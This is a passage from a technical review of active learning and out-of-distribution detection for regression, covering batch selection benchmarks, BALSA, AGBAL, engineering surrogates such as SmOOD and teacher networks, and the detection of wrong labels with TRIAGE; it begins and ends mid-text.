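| 1, 3, 5 and 9 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The committee now picks 7 and 6.9, so the second label adds almost nothing and the gap between 0 and 4 stays empty. Core-set also picks 7 first, but then picks 2 because 6.9 is only 0.1 from a point it has already chosen.

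Ren and colleagues found this effect in their experiments when they measured how far each selected input was from its nearest neighbour in the same batch. As the pool grew, this distance fell for the uncertainty methods and rose for core-set. On the robot arm, the three methods that clearly lost to random choice also chose much less varied batches than random choice did. Even when Ren and colleagues knew the true errors in advance and selected the inputs with the largest ones, the batches became more alike as the pool grew.

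*Enhancing Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression with Imperfect Data Guided Selection* (Min, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven other data sets, with batches of 200. On average, the area under the error curve was 12 percent larger than for random choice when the algorithm took the highest-scoring candidates, and 8 percent smaller when it used a farthest-point rule.

Two methods that reward distance from labelled inputs, the density-aware core-set and the committee with diversity and density, still sometimes lost to random choice. Both also include a density term, which favours candidates that resemble their neighbours. This makes sense when some inputs are much more common than others, but Ren and colleagues drew their pools at random from the whole input range, so the term may have rewarded little more than clusters that formed by chance.

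The test also suited core-set in some ways. The 4,000 test inputs were spread evenly over the input range, which core-set aims to cover. If most future inputs came from a small part of that range, many of the labels core-set chose would be of little use. None of the problems had more than 14 input variables, and the distances core-set relies on often become less informative when there are many more. The starting data and the pools also covered the same range, so there was no large training-data gap to find. The benchmark therefore tests how well the methods choose among familiar inputs. An OOD score could be more useful where the pool contains a region that the training data lack.

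### What a shortage of labels damages

Most selection methods depend on a model, and the first model is trained on very few labels. Wu starts with one more label than there are features. A linear model then has as many parameters as labels, so without a penalty on large coefficients it can usually fit every label exactly, and its training errors can't be used to estimate its errors elsewhere. The features that a neural network learns from 80 examples, and the distances computed from them, may be just as unreliable. Core-set avoided this problem in the 2023 benchmark because it measured distances between the original inputs.

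*On Initial Pools for Deep Active Learning* (Chandra, Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of choosing which examples to label first, but couldn't show conclusively that any was better than random choice in the long run.

Thresholds are also less reliable when there are few reference samples. The rule from the first section sorts the distances of $n$ reference samples and uses the value at position $n(1-\alpha)$ as the threshold. With 20 samples and a tolerance of 5 percent, the threshold is the 19th value. A new familiar input is equally likely to fall into any of the 21 places before, between and after the sorted values, and two of these places lie above the threshold. The expected share of false alarms is therefore 2/21, or 9.5 percent, almost twice the intended share. In a single project, the share could easily be between 2 and 22 percent. With 1,000 samples, the expected share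 is 5.1 percent.

The pool ratio is only one of many settings. Ren and colleagues chose the size of each network and its training settings with 2,000 random labelled examples per problem, almost as many as the loop used. They acknowledge that a real user wouldn't have these extra examples. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* suggests that the settings mostly matter in combination, in which case tuning them one at a time would reveal little.

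The test set also needs labels. The 2023 benchmark used 4,000 labels for testing, nearly twice as many as for training. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of work on wildlife recordings and images, found that researchers almost never count validation labels in their labeling budget.

A small test set can hide the effect of selection. If a model's errors follow a normal distribution, 100 test labels give its MAE only to within about 8 percent (one standard error). Testing two models on the same 100 samples makes the comparison more precise, because samples that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other, but a gain of 5 percent could still go unnoticed. The results of random choice also vary from run to run. The biodiversity review mentions differences of up to 13 percent between studies that tested random choice on the same data with the same settings,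 and therefore recommends repeating the random baseline several times.

Even with a large test set, it may be unclear which method is better, because different error measures can disagree. In the car-seal project from the first section, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* compares active learning at about 76,000 labels with the best random result, at 60,000. Active learning had a 37 percent lower mean squared error but a 25 percent higher mean absolute error. It apparently avoided some large errors but made more small ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a large error does, which the user should decide before seeing the results.

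### Disagreement between predicted distributions

Committee methods usually compare single-number predictions, but some regression networks predict a distribution, for example a house price of 300,000 euros with a standard deviation of 50,000. A wide distribution can mean that the model lacks data or that prices for such houses vary a lot. In the second case, more labels won't make the distribution narrower, so the inputs with the widest distributions aren't always the best ones to label.

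Werner and Schmidt-Thieme (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning by Distribution Disagreement*, try to separate the two causes with a method called BALSA. It switches off a random selection of the network's neurons, records the predicted distribution, and repeats this several times. The score is the total difference between successive distributions:

$$s(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \mathrm{KL}\left(\hat p_i(y \mid x),\, \hat p_{i+1}(y \mid x)\right).$$

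Here $\hat p_i$ is the distribution from version $i$ of the network, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one distribution describes data from another. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, it equals $(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(2\sigma^2)$.

The table shows the score for four houses and two versions of a network. Prices are in thousands of euros, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

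| House | Version 1 | Version 2 | BALSA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 ± 50 | 300 ± 50 | 0 |
| B | 300 ± 10 | 340 ± 10 | 8 |
| C | 300 ± 50 | 340 ± 50 | 0.32 |
| D | 300 ± 10 | 300 ± 50 | 1.13 |

A rule that picks the widest distributions would choose houses A and C. BALSA ranks B first because each version of the model predicts a narrow distribution for it, but those distributions differ. It also gives D a fairly high score, although a committee method that compares only average predictions would measure no disagreement there.

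Werner and Schmidt-Thieme tested BALSA on four data sets (Parkinson's disease, superconductors, a robot arm and diamond prices), starting with 200 labels. The baselines included core-set, two other methods based on the geometry of the data, and simple measures of the distribution's width. They ran each experiment 30 times. When the methods selected one label at a time, BALSA had the best average rank by likelihood, which measures how much probability the model assigns to the true values. Core-set had the best average rank by MAE, by a narrow margin. These ranks don't measure how large the differences in likelihood or MAE were.

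Labeling one point at a time also avoids near-duplicates, because the network can retrain before the next choice. With batches of 50 and 200, BALSA and the other uncertainty methods gradually lost their advantage over random choice. Core-set declined even faster, unlike in the 2023 benchmark, possibly because Werner and Schmidt-Thieme measured its distances between the network's learned features instead of between the original inputs.

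BALSA doesn't solve the problem of tuning without labels. Werner and Schmidt-Thieme tuned their networks on four random labelled subsets, each as large as the whole labelling budget. For the Parkinson's data, where the budget was 800 labels, tuning could have used up to 3,200 different labels out of 3,760. They also chose the share of neurons to switch off by comparing active learning results across all four data sets.

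### Borrowing errors from related data

Min and colleagues' method, AGBAL, uses labelled data from a related but different source, such as sensor logs with recording errors or driving data from another environment. Developers often discard such data because it doesn't match the task. AGBAL uses it only to estimate where the model is wrong.

The method builds on *A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (2022), which combines ways of comparing inputs with ways of choosing a batch. The comparison can use the gradient $\partial f(x)/\partial\theta$, which shows how strongly a prediction reacts to changes in the network's weights $\theta$. This measures sensitivity, but a prediction can be sensitive and still correct. By the chain rule, the effect of a label on training is a product of two factors:

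$$\frac{\partial\, l(y, f(x))}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial\, l(y, f(x))}{\partial f(x)} \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta}.$$

For squared error, the first factor is $2(f(x)-y)$, twice the prediction error, and calculating it requires the label $y$. AGBAL estimates it in three steps:

1. Estimate how much more common each auxiliary example would be in the target data than in the auxiliary data (the density ratio).
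2. Calculate the model's error on each auxiliary example.
3. Average these errors, giving more weight to examples with a high density ratio.

The estimate then multiplies the gradient. In the formula on Min and colleagues' conference slides, the average is the same for every candidate, so it couldn't change their order. The weights presumably also depend on how close each auxiliary example is to the candidate.

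The tests used two artificial and five real data sets, starting with 200 labels and adding 200 in each of 15 rounds. The table shows how much five of the seven selection rules changed the area under the error curve compared with random choice, averaged over the data sets.

| Selection rule | Without auxiliary data | With AGBAL |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scores | +12% | −10% |
| Farthest point | −8% | −10% |
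| Farthest point in the largest cluster | −7% | −9% |
| Random, but favouring distant points | −10% | −14% |
| Largest determinant | −6% | −14% |

AGBAL helped most where the original rule performed worst. The best rule with auxiliary data beat the best rule without it by only about 4 percentage points. Across the seven rules and seven data sets, the versions without auxiliary data did worse than random choice in 13 of 49 comparisons, while AGBAL did worse in 3, all on the diamond data. The last rule in the table is related to the D-optimality that Podryabinkin and Shapeev used for atomic simulations.

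AGBAL did not always beat methods without auxiliary data, although Min and colleagues write that it "consistently outperforms" them. With the cluster rule, it made the results worse on four of the five real data sets. With the farthest-point rule, it increased the error on two of the five, and on both artificial data sets when the auxiliary data differed most from the target.

AGBAL also has auxiliary data that random choice doesn't have in this comparison. A fairer baseline would train on the same auxiliary data and then add random labels. AGBAL partly answers the objection from 2023, because it estimates errors without requiring more labels from the target data. But it needs suitable auxiliary data and a good estimate of the density ratio, and Min and colleagues didn't test it with a badly chosen pool ratio. Users could also tune the method by running trial loops on labelled auxiliary data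 before labelling any target data, but it isn't known whether the best settings would carry over.

### Benchmarks from 2026

Nguyen and colleagues try to tune the selection rule while the loop is running. They start from improved greedy sampling, which multiplies a candidate's distance from labelled inputs by the difference between its predicted value and known labels. If either factor is close to zero, so is the product. A candidate with a distance of 0.01 and a difference of 0.9 scores 0.009, while one with values of 0.3 and 0.2 scores 0.06. They replace the product with a weighted sum. With equal weights, the first candidate scores 0.455 and the second 0.25, so the first now ranks higher.

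The best weight varies between data sets. In an artificial test, a fixed weight of 0.25 on distance gave an error area 9.5 percent larger than the original product rule, while a weight of 0.75 did well. The paper's learning algorithm, which adjusts the weight after each label using cross-validation on the labelled set, gave an area 5.7 percent smaller. Some of this gain may come from the error metric, which counts labelled samples as perfect predictions, so labelling samples in the test's very noisy region lowers the measured error.

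The algorithm also needs labels to learn a good weight. On small data sets, such as 308 measurements of yacht hulls, it did about as well as fixed rules because it was still in its learning phase when every sample had been labelled. A simpler version that chooses between three weights needed a median of about 4 percent fewer labels than the product rule to reach the same accuracy.

These data sets have noisier labels than the 2023 benchmark, and uncertainty methods were again unreliable. On some noisy artificial data, the committee and a similar method had error areas more than 40 percent larger than the product rule's. A method combining density with diversity also did consistently worse than the product rule. Core-set did less well than in 2023 and often had larger errors than the product rule, so distance alone isn't always the best choice.

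Espinosa Castañeda, Dale and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Active Learning Builds Materials Datasets for Current and Future Objectives*, tested whether materials chosen to help predict one property also help predict others. They used mixed pools from four sets of DFT calculations and started with a random 1 percent of the available materials. When they chose materials by the disagreement between a random forest and boosted trees, the error area for the chosen property was 6.6 percent smaller than with random choice. For two other properties of the same materials, it was on average 2.3 percent larger than with random choice.

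Adding diversity reduced this loss by an amount that depended on the method. One method searches for batches that combine high disagreement with materials that differ from each other and from those already labelled. It did worse than random choice on the other properties in 20 of 120 cases, by at most 3.2 percent. Another method, which picks varied materials from the top tenth of a randomised ranking, gave the largest average gain for the chosen property, but did worse than random choice on the other properties in 50 of the 120 cases, by up to 13.4 percent.

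## Engineering simulations and the difference between distance and error

Before building an aircraft or a submarine hull, engineers test thousands of candidate designs in physics simulations. To save time, they often simulate only some of the designs, train a regression model called a surrogate on the results, and use its predictions for the rest. The surrogate's inputs are design variables, such as wing shape, and its label is the quantity that the simulator calculates, such as the runway length the aircraft needs. Each new label therefore requires another simulation.

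As with the interatomic potentials described earlier, which are surrogates for DFT, engineers can use a score to decide which predictions to replace with a simulation or which simulations to add to the training data. In both cases, they care more about whether a prediction is wrong than whether the design is unusual.

Altieri, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Norms*, define the ideal detector for this purpose. For a prediction $f(x)$, a label $y$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, it flags an input when

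$$P\bigl(|y-f(x)|>\epsilon \mid x\bigr) > \gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how cautious the detector is. Suppose the estate agent tolerates errors of up to 20,000 euros and sets $\gamma$ to 0.1. If 15 percent of renovated 90-square-metre houses sell for a price outside that tolerance, the detector flags them all, however many similar houses the training data contain. A distance score would pass them.

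A detector that ranks inputs by their true probability of a large error catches at least as many large errors as any other detector with the same false-alarm rate. Nobody knows that probability, so a detector has to estimate it from labelled examples. Two methods from 2022 did this for engineering surrogates, one using the smoothness of the surrogate's output and the other using a second network.

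### Smoothness as a warning sign

Physical simulations usually give smooth results. If a wing gets one millimetre longer, the aircraft's maximum take-off weight should hardly change. When a tiny change in the input makes the surrogate's prediction jump, the surrogate is probably wrong there. Ben Braiek, Tfaily and colleagues (2022), in *SmOOD*, built a detector on this idea and tested it on a simulator from the aircraft maker Bombardier. It works as follows:

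1. Train a neural network on simulated designs and measure its errors on validation designs.
2. Mark every validation design whose error exceeds the upper end of the expected range.
3. Change each validation design slightly, many times over, and record how the network's output reacts.
4. Train a classifier to recognise the marked designs from these reactions.
5. For a new design, use the network's prediction if the classifier's risk score is below 0.5, and run the simulator otherwise.

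The simplest of the reactions in step 3 is the average change in the output,

$$S(x) = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\bigr|,$$

where $\Delta$ is a small random change to the design variables. The classifier also gets the variance of this change, and two similar measures based on the slope of the network's output. Since marked designs are rare, Ben Braiek and colleagues added artificial examples of them before training it.

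SmOOD calls the designs it flags "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but not in the usual sense. A design in the middle of the training data counts as OOD if the network gets it wrong, and a very unusual one doesn't if the prediction is good, so SmOOD is an error predictor.

The data consisted of 2,259 training designs and 1,960 test designs, described by 15 variables. The table shows the results for three quantities.

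| | Take-off weight | Time to climb | Runway length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test designs with large errors | 1.2% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Share of these that SmOOD caught | 91% | 93% | 73% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 72% | 70% | 76% |
| Fall in RMS error after simulating the flagged designs | 47% | 45% | 12% |
| Speed compared with simulating everything | 68 times | 14 times | 94 times |

(The paper's own table gives 14 times for runway length as well, but its running times imply 94, and so does the average of 58 that it reports.)

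For take-off weight, these figures mean that SmOOD sent about 29 of the 1,960 designs to the simulator and those 29 had caused 72 percent of the squared error. Simulating 29 random designs would have lowered the RMS error by less than 1 percent.

The baseline was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty with every prediction. Its uncertainties were no higher for designs with large errors than for the others. Ben Braiek and colleagues also gave it a simple detector that compares each prediction with the known results for neighbouring designs. The detector caught 2 to 10 percent of the large errors. However, the baseline used a different surrogate as well as a different detector. The Gaussian process was much less accurate for time to climb, where 41 percent of its test predictions counted as large errors, so its detector had a different task. Testing this detector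 on the neural network would have been more informative.

The error fell only because simulator results replaced predictions, as the network stayed the same. Bombardier's engineers suggested storing the flagged designs and retraining on them after each round of design work, but the paper leaves this as the next step. SmOOD's results show that it can find bad predictions, but not that retraining on the flagged designs improves the surrogate.

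Smoothness also can't reveal every error. The estate agent's straight line has the same slope at 90 and at 2,000 square metres, so the reactions in step 3 would be identical for both houses. An output that changes steeply may also be correct. For example, time to climb can change abruptly between similar designs if one fails to take off properly. The classifier can learn some of these exceptions, but only from examples in the validation data.

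### A second network that predicts failure

Vardhan, Timalsina and colleagues (2022), in *Data efficient surrogate modeling for engineering design*, did retrain on the labels they selected. They call the surrogate the student and use a smaller network, the teacher, to predict where the student fails:

1. Train the student on the labelled designs.
2. Mark each labelled design as a failure if the student's prediction is off by more than 5 percent.
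3. Train the teacher to predict from the design variables whether a design is a failure.
4. Let the teacher estimate the probability of failure for every design in the pool, and collect those with at least 50 percent.
5. Choose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the next batch at random from this group and the remainder at random from the other designs.
6. Simulate the batch, add it to the training data and start again.

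Step 5 includes random designs because the teacher also has gaps in its training data. It learns only from labelled designs, so its estimates for a region with no labelled designs are extrapolations, like the student's.

Vardhan and colleagues tested the method on three problems: the stress in an underwater pressure vessel, the efficiency of a propeller, and the drag on the hull of an unmanned submarine. Accuracy in the table is the share of test predictions within 5 percent of the simulator's result.

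| | Pressure vessel | Propeller | Hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design variables | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Designs in the pool | 11,311 | about 200,000 | 3,021 |
| Labels used | 2,500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Accuracy with random choice | 83.8% | 55.1% | 94.3% |
| Highest failure probabilities only | 83.1% | 31.8% | 88.3% |
| Varied batch from the highest probabilities | 57.3% | 35.8% | 90.6% |
| A quarter from likely failures ($\varepsilon=0.25$) | 85.9% | 67.2% | 95.9% |
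| All from likely failures ($\varepsilon=1$) | 87.6% | 58.0% | 97.1% |

Labelling the designs with the highest failure probabilities gave worse results than random choice on all three problems. Near-duplicates probably explain part of this, as in the benchmarks of the previous section. But they can't be the whole explanation, because choosing a varied batch from the top of the ranking made the results much worse for the pressure vessel. The teacher's estimates seem to have been good enough to divide the pool roughly in two, but not to rank the designs within the half with higher failure probabilities.

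A vessel label takes about 200 seconds to compute, so 2,500 labels take almost six days. A version that gradually increases $\varepsilon$ matched the accuracy of random selection with 42 percent fewer labels, which saved more than two days. Training the teacher and applying it to the pool took about two minutes per round, or less than two hours in total.

The test sets make some of these gains uncertain. Vardhan and colleagues tested each method on the designs it had not chosen to label, so a method that chose difficult designs got an easier test. For the hull, the best method had about 73 failures among the 2,521 remaining designs, and random choice had about 144. Removing 71 more difficult designs than random choice could produce this difference without any improvement in the surrogate. For the vessel, removing 335 more would be enough. The propeller result is much more convincing because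 the 2,500 labeled designs were a tiny part of the pool of 200,000.

The study also doesn't compare the method with a committee or a distance rule, only with random choice and other ways of using the teacher's estimates. The 5 percent tolerance may lead the method to label some cases where the error is harmless. A vessel just below the surface is under almost no stress, so even a small error there can exceed 5 percent.

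Failure predictors are still in use. The classifier that Mehdi and colleagues trained for interatomic potentials in 2026 works on the same principle.

### Shifting every feature by four standard deviations

Papers on OOD detection usually measure something else, namely how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A recent example for regression is Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*. Their score uses the state of each neuron in a trained network,

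$$\hat z = \sigma\left(z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\right).$$

Here $z$ is the neuron's output, $L$ is the distance between the network's prediction and its average prediction, and $\sigma$ maps the result to between 0 and 1. For each neuron, a histogram records how often each state occurs on familiar data. An input gets a high score if it puts many neurons into states that were rare or absent in that data.

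Franke and colleagues tested the neuron score on ten ordinary tabular data sets. To create unfamiliar inputs, they increased every feature of real examples by about four standard deviations. They calculated the correlation between each method's score and whether an input was real or altered. The neuron score had the highest correlation on six data sets, ahead of a committee of ten networks and a method that switches off random neurons.

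This is a very easy test. If a single feature follows a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the real and the altered values wrongly flags about 2 percent of the real examples and misses about 4 percent of the altered ones. Averaging the standardised values of ten independent features separates the two groups almost perfectly, without any network. In the estate agent's data, the shift would turn a house of 90 square metres into one of 216 and increase the number of rooms, the age and the distance from the city centre by similarly large amounts.

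Choosing what to label is harder because the candidates are usually real inputs that differ from the training data by varying amounts in a few features. A score can separate two distant groups and still rank the candidates within each group badly. The altered inputs also have no measured or simulated labels, so the test can't show whether the model was wrong on them or whether training on them would have helped.

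The neuron score had another advantage, because Franke and colleagues tuned its settings on examples they had altered in the same way. When they compared each score with the squared error on unaltered test data, the neuron score had the weakest correlation of the three methods on seven of the ten data sets. They regard this as a strength, since the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and not to ordinary errors. But someone looking for the designs on which a surrogate fails would want a score that correlates strongly with the error.

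### The wrong question

Li and colleagues, whose example of cats, dogs and an aeroplane appeared in the first section, argue that no adjustment of the scores can solve this kind of problem. They criticise class probabilities, distances between embeddings, committee disagreement and density models. Their examples come mostly from image classification, but each objection has a counterpart in regression.

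Embeddings can lose the information that makes an input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The embeddings of dogs overlapped almost completely with those of cats. A random dog image had a larger Mahalanobis distance than a random image from the training classes only 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that predicts house prices from photographs might similarly reduce each photograph to an estimate of floor area, so that a houseboat would have the same embedding as a house of the same size.

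Committee disagreement can shrink towards zero as the training data grow, even if the new data fill no gap. Suppose the agent's prices vary randomly around the line with a standard deviation of 20,000 euros. The standard error of the line at 2,000 square metres is about 607,000 euros with one sale at each of the five floor areas, and about 61,000 euros with 100 sales at each. A committee of such lines would agree ten times more closely about the château's price, although the château is as far from the training data as before.

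Density models don't measure the right quantity either, according to Li and colleagues, because the probability that an input comes from another distribution depends on

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},$$

and a density model estimates only the denominator. For example, let the training data follow a normal distribution around 0 and the new data one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The density score $-\log p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is higher for an input of −3 than for one of 2. But the ratio is 7.4 at 2 and only 0.0003 at −3, so the input at 2 is far more likely to be new.

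This last objection is weaker when choosing what to label, because the pool is a sample of the new distribution. The galaxy maps counted labelled and unlabelled galaxies in each cell, which gives a rough estimate of the ratio. The objection to committees is also weaker, because a label adds little where the prediction is already right. But like the extrapolation grade, a committee can't show whether the formula has the right form.

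### Counting only the features that matter

Lu and Ishwaran (2025) give the best reply for regression in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority*. They agree that being unusual isn't enough, and propose looking for inputs that are unusual in the features the model relies on. The dissimilarity index for maps also emphasises these features.

The outPro method starts from a random forest and a set of features that matter for its predictions. Each tree assigns a new input to a group defined by conditions such as "more than 80 square metres" and "less than 5 kilometres from the centre". OutPro drops these conditions one at a time and records which training examples then fall into the same group. Examples that do so often, and about equally often for each important feature, count as neighbours. The score is the input's average distance to at least 50 of these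 neighbours, with more weight on the more important features.

In a simulation with ten features, five of which affected the label, Lu and Ishwaran shifted the most important feature by between 0.05 and 2 standard deviations. An input counted as unfamiliar if the shift took it outside the range from 0 to 1. For shifts of up to 0.5 standard deviations, most versions of outPro clearly beat the other methods, including committees, Gaussian processes and nearest-neighbour distances in a network's embedding. At 1 and 2 standard deviations, every method improved and the differences narrowed. The neuron study used a larger shift, of four standard deviations, and applied it to every feature.

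They also altered inputs from 61 real data sets in three ways. OutPro ranked first for two of the alterations. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance ranked first for the third, where the test also used a Mahalanobis distance to decide which inputs were unfamiliar. A sensitivity score, the average slope of the network's output, was among the weaker methods in the simulation and on several sets of gene data. This score is similar to one part of SmOOD, but it lacks SmOOD's classifier, which learns from known errors.

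Lu and Ishwaran say they aim to detect inputs for which the relation between features and label has changed, but no score based only on inputs can detect such a change. Their simulation instead tested covariate shift in important features. The benchmarks also didn't measure the model's error on the altered inputs. At a shift of 0.05 standard deviations, an unfamiliar input lies at most 0.014 outside the training range, where the forest's prediction may still be accurate. OutPro is therefore a better distance score, which makes it more useful for finding gaps, but it doesn't predict errors.

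### Good detectors and good labels

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested whether the methods that detect unfamiliar inputs best also choose the best labels. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, whereas aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels themselves. For squared error, the two add up:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-f(x))^2 \mid x\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\bigr] + \bigl(f(x)-\mu(x)\bigr)^2,$$

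where $\mu(x)$ is the true average label for input $x$. The last term is the regret, the part of the error that a perfect model would avoid. Suppose houses of a certain kind sell for 300,000 euros on average, with a standard deviation of 40,000, and the model predicts 320,000. In thousands of euros, the expected squared error is 1,600 + 400 = 2,000. More labels could remove at most 400 of it. Simulators that return the same result every time have no such randomness, so all of a surrogate's error is regret.

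Detection and label selection have different ideal scores. For detection it is the density ratio that Li and colleagues use, which doesn't depend on the model's predictions at all. For choosing a single label, it is the expected fall in the model's average error $R$ after retraining:

$$s(x) = R(D) - \mathbb{E}_y\bigl[R(D \cup \{(x,y)\})\bigr].$$

This differs from the regret, which measures the error at one input before retraining. A one-off input like the agent's château may have a very large regret but a score near zero.

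Paplhám and colleagues first compared the ideal scores on an artificial regression problem in which they knew everything exactly. One region had a rapidly changing curve, another had few training examples, and a third had very noisy labels. For each score, they selected the 20 percent of inputs it ranked highest. The sets for detection, regret and two versions of label selection shared at most about half their inputs. The inputs with the highest total error, which lay mostly in the noisy region, hardly overlapped with the detection and label-selection sets.

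They then tested fourteen practical methods on real data. The regression task was to predict how old people in photographs look, using several human guesses per photograph. One group of unfamiliar images contained drawings, dolls and animals, and the other contained photographs of other objects and places. The rank correlation between how well the methods detected unfamiliar images and how well they selected what to label was 0.21 for the first group and 0.31 for the second. With only fourteen methods, correlations this small could easily be due to chance. In image classification, the same correlation was about 0.35 on one data set and had a median of −0.21 across a group of others.

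Selecting photographs by regret didn't work best even when the regret was known exactly. Paplhám and colleagues had several guesses per photograph, so they could calculate the regret and label the photographs where it was highest. On the age task, this reduced the test error by 3 to 8 percent compared with random choice, but ordinary uncertainty scores generally did better. On the classification data, selecting by regret was usually close to random choice or worse. An error predictor like the teacher network has the same limitation, since a large error at one input doesn't show how much labeling it would reduce errors at other inputs.

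An important limitation of the test is that the photographs available for labelling came from the same source as the training data, so there was no large gap to find and being able to recognise dolls didn't help. In a mixed pool like the one with the new alloys, a good detector may well also be good at choosing what to label. Still, the results show that detection scores alone are weak evidence for a labelling method.

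### Four pressure vessels

A simplified pressure vessel shows how distance and error can come apart. Suppose the simulator gives a stress of

$$\text{stress} = \text{pressure} \times \frac{\text{radius}}{\text{wall thickness}},$$

the radius is always 100 millimetres, and the water pressure rises by 1 megapascal (MPa) per 100 metres of depth. Engineers have simulated walls of 10, 20, 25 and 30 millimetres at depths of 100, 200 and 300 metres. Their surrogate assumes that stress is proportional to depth, which is correct, and draws straight lines between the simulated thicknesses, which is only an approximation.

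The distance rule flags designs that differ from every simulated one by more than 100 metres in depth or 10 millimetres in wall thickness. The error predictor was trained on additional test runs at the same depths. It learned that predictions are often off by more than 5 percent for walls thinner than 20 millimetres, but not for thicker ones.

| Design | Prediction (MPa) | Simulator (MPa) | Distance rule | Error predictor |
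|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, small error: 200 m, 22 mm | 9.2 | 9.1 | Passes it, correctly | Passes it, correctly |
| Near, large error: 200 m, 14 mm | 16.0 | 14.3 | Misses the error | Flags it, correctly |
| Far, small error: 1,000 m, 22 mm | 46.0 | 45.5 | Flags a good prediction | Passes it, correctly |
| Far, large error: 200 m, 60 mm | −1.3 | 3.3 | Flags it, correctly | Misses the error |

The error predictor is right about the deep vessel only because the surrogate's errors happen not to depend on depth. It had no test runs below 300 metres, so it would have passed the vessel even if the surrogate had been wrong there. The same kind of extrapolation fails for the 60-millimetre wall, where the surrogate predicts a negative stress, which is impossible under this formula.

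If the engineers can afford two simulations, they should choose the vessels with walls of 14 and 60 millimetres, but neither rule flags both. Simulating every vessel that either rule flags would catch both errors but add one unnecessary run, for the deep vessel. After the run at 60 millimetres, the engineers can add that error to the error predictor's training data, so that the predictor can start to flag other vessels with thick walls.

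## Wrong labels and relabelling

The simulators in the previous section return the same result every time, but people and instruments can produce wrong labels. Developers can compare a sample's label with the model's prediction. Apart from faulty inputs, such as the mistyped floor area in the first section, a large difference between the two can have four causes.

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
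| Wrong label | Someone typed a price of 420,000 euros instead of 240,000 | Correct the label |
| Noisy measurement | Two valuers disagree widely about the same house | Measure again and average |
| Rare but valid case | The house is a houseboat | Keep the label and collect more nearby |
| Concept shift | Prices have doubled | Replace the old labels |

Deleting the sample is cheaper than any of these, but it makes sense only if the label is wrong and nobody can correct it.

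### How TRIAGE sorts labelled samples

Seedat, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *TRIAGE*, compare each label with a distribution of plausible values and repeat the comparison while the model is learning. Their method needs a model that trains in steps, such as a neural network or boosted trees, and a separate calibration set of labelled samples. At each saved stage of training, called a checkpoint, it works as follows:

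1. Calculate the model's error on each calibration sample, and divide it by the average error of the nearest calibration samples.
2. For a training sample, multiply these scaled errors by the average error near that sample and add the results to its prediction. This gives the predictive distribution.
3. Find the position of the recorded label in this distribution.

The paper writes the score as

$$T(x,y,\theta) = P(y \le f_\theta(x)),$$

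where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters at the checkpoint. Read literally, this formula gives every sample practically the same score, because the method builds each distribution around the prediction $f_\theta(x)$ in the same way. The names of the groups below make sense if the score is instead the share of the distribution below the recorded label. If the label is higher than $i$ of the $q$ values in the distribution, that share is

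$$T = \frac{i+\tau}{q+1},$$

where $\tau$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model predicts 270,000 euros for a house that sold for 285,000, and nearby errors average 10,000. The scaled error is 1.5. If this is larger than eight of nine calibration errors, and $\tau$ is 0.5, the score is 0.85.

The method then calculates the mean and standard deviation of each sample's scores over all checkpoints. A sample is under-estimated if its mean is at least 0.75 and its scores vary little, which means the predictions stayed below the label for most of training. It is over-estimated if its mean is at most 0.25 and its scores vary little. All other samples count as well-estimated.

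The groups show the direction of the error but not its cause. The under-estimated group would include both a property whose price was recorded with an extra zero and a château that the model undervalues.

TRIAGE can't score a sample without a label. It can audit existing data, but it can't screen the unlabelled inputs in a pool.

### American data for British patients

Seedat and colleagues used ten data sets with roughly 500 to 100,000 samples, on subjects such as hospital stays, house prices and concrete. In one test, they predicted levels of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, in British patients. The training data came from about 20,000 American patients, and a small group of British patients served as the calibration set. The table compares the mean squared error from training only on the well-estimated American patients with the error from three alternatives.

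| British patients with labels | Well-estimated Americans | All Americans | British only | All Americans and British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.051 | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.060 |
| 50 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| 200 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 500 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

With 50 British patients, filtering reduced the error by 28 percent compared with using all the American data. With 300 or more, training directly on the British data worked better. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on both the filtered American data and the British data, which might have done better still.

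The American patients whom the filter removed typically had more advanced cancer and higher PSA levels. Their labels were probably correct, so the gain came from making the training data more like the British data rather than from removing wrong labels.

Seedat and colleagues also use the share of well-estimated samples to judge whether new data is worth acquiring. This share rose as they added more informative features. When they compared two synthetic versions of a data set, the version with the higher share was the better one in eight of nine cases. But the same generator produced the version with the higher share all nine times, so always choosing that generator would have worked equally well. They didn't test whether the share can be used to choose which new samples to collect.

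### Wrong label or uncertain model

Zhou, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Errors in a Numerical Response via any Regression Model*, try to separate wrong labels from regions where the model is merely uncertain. They divide the gap between label and prediction by the sum of two uncertainties:

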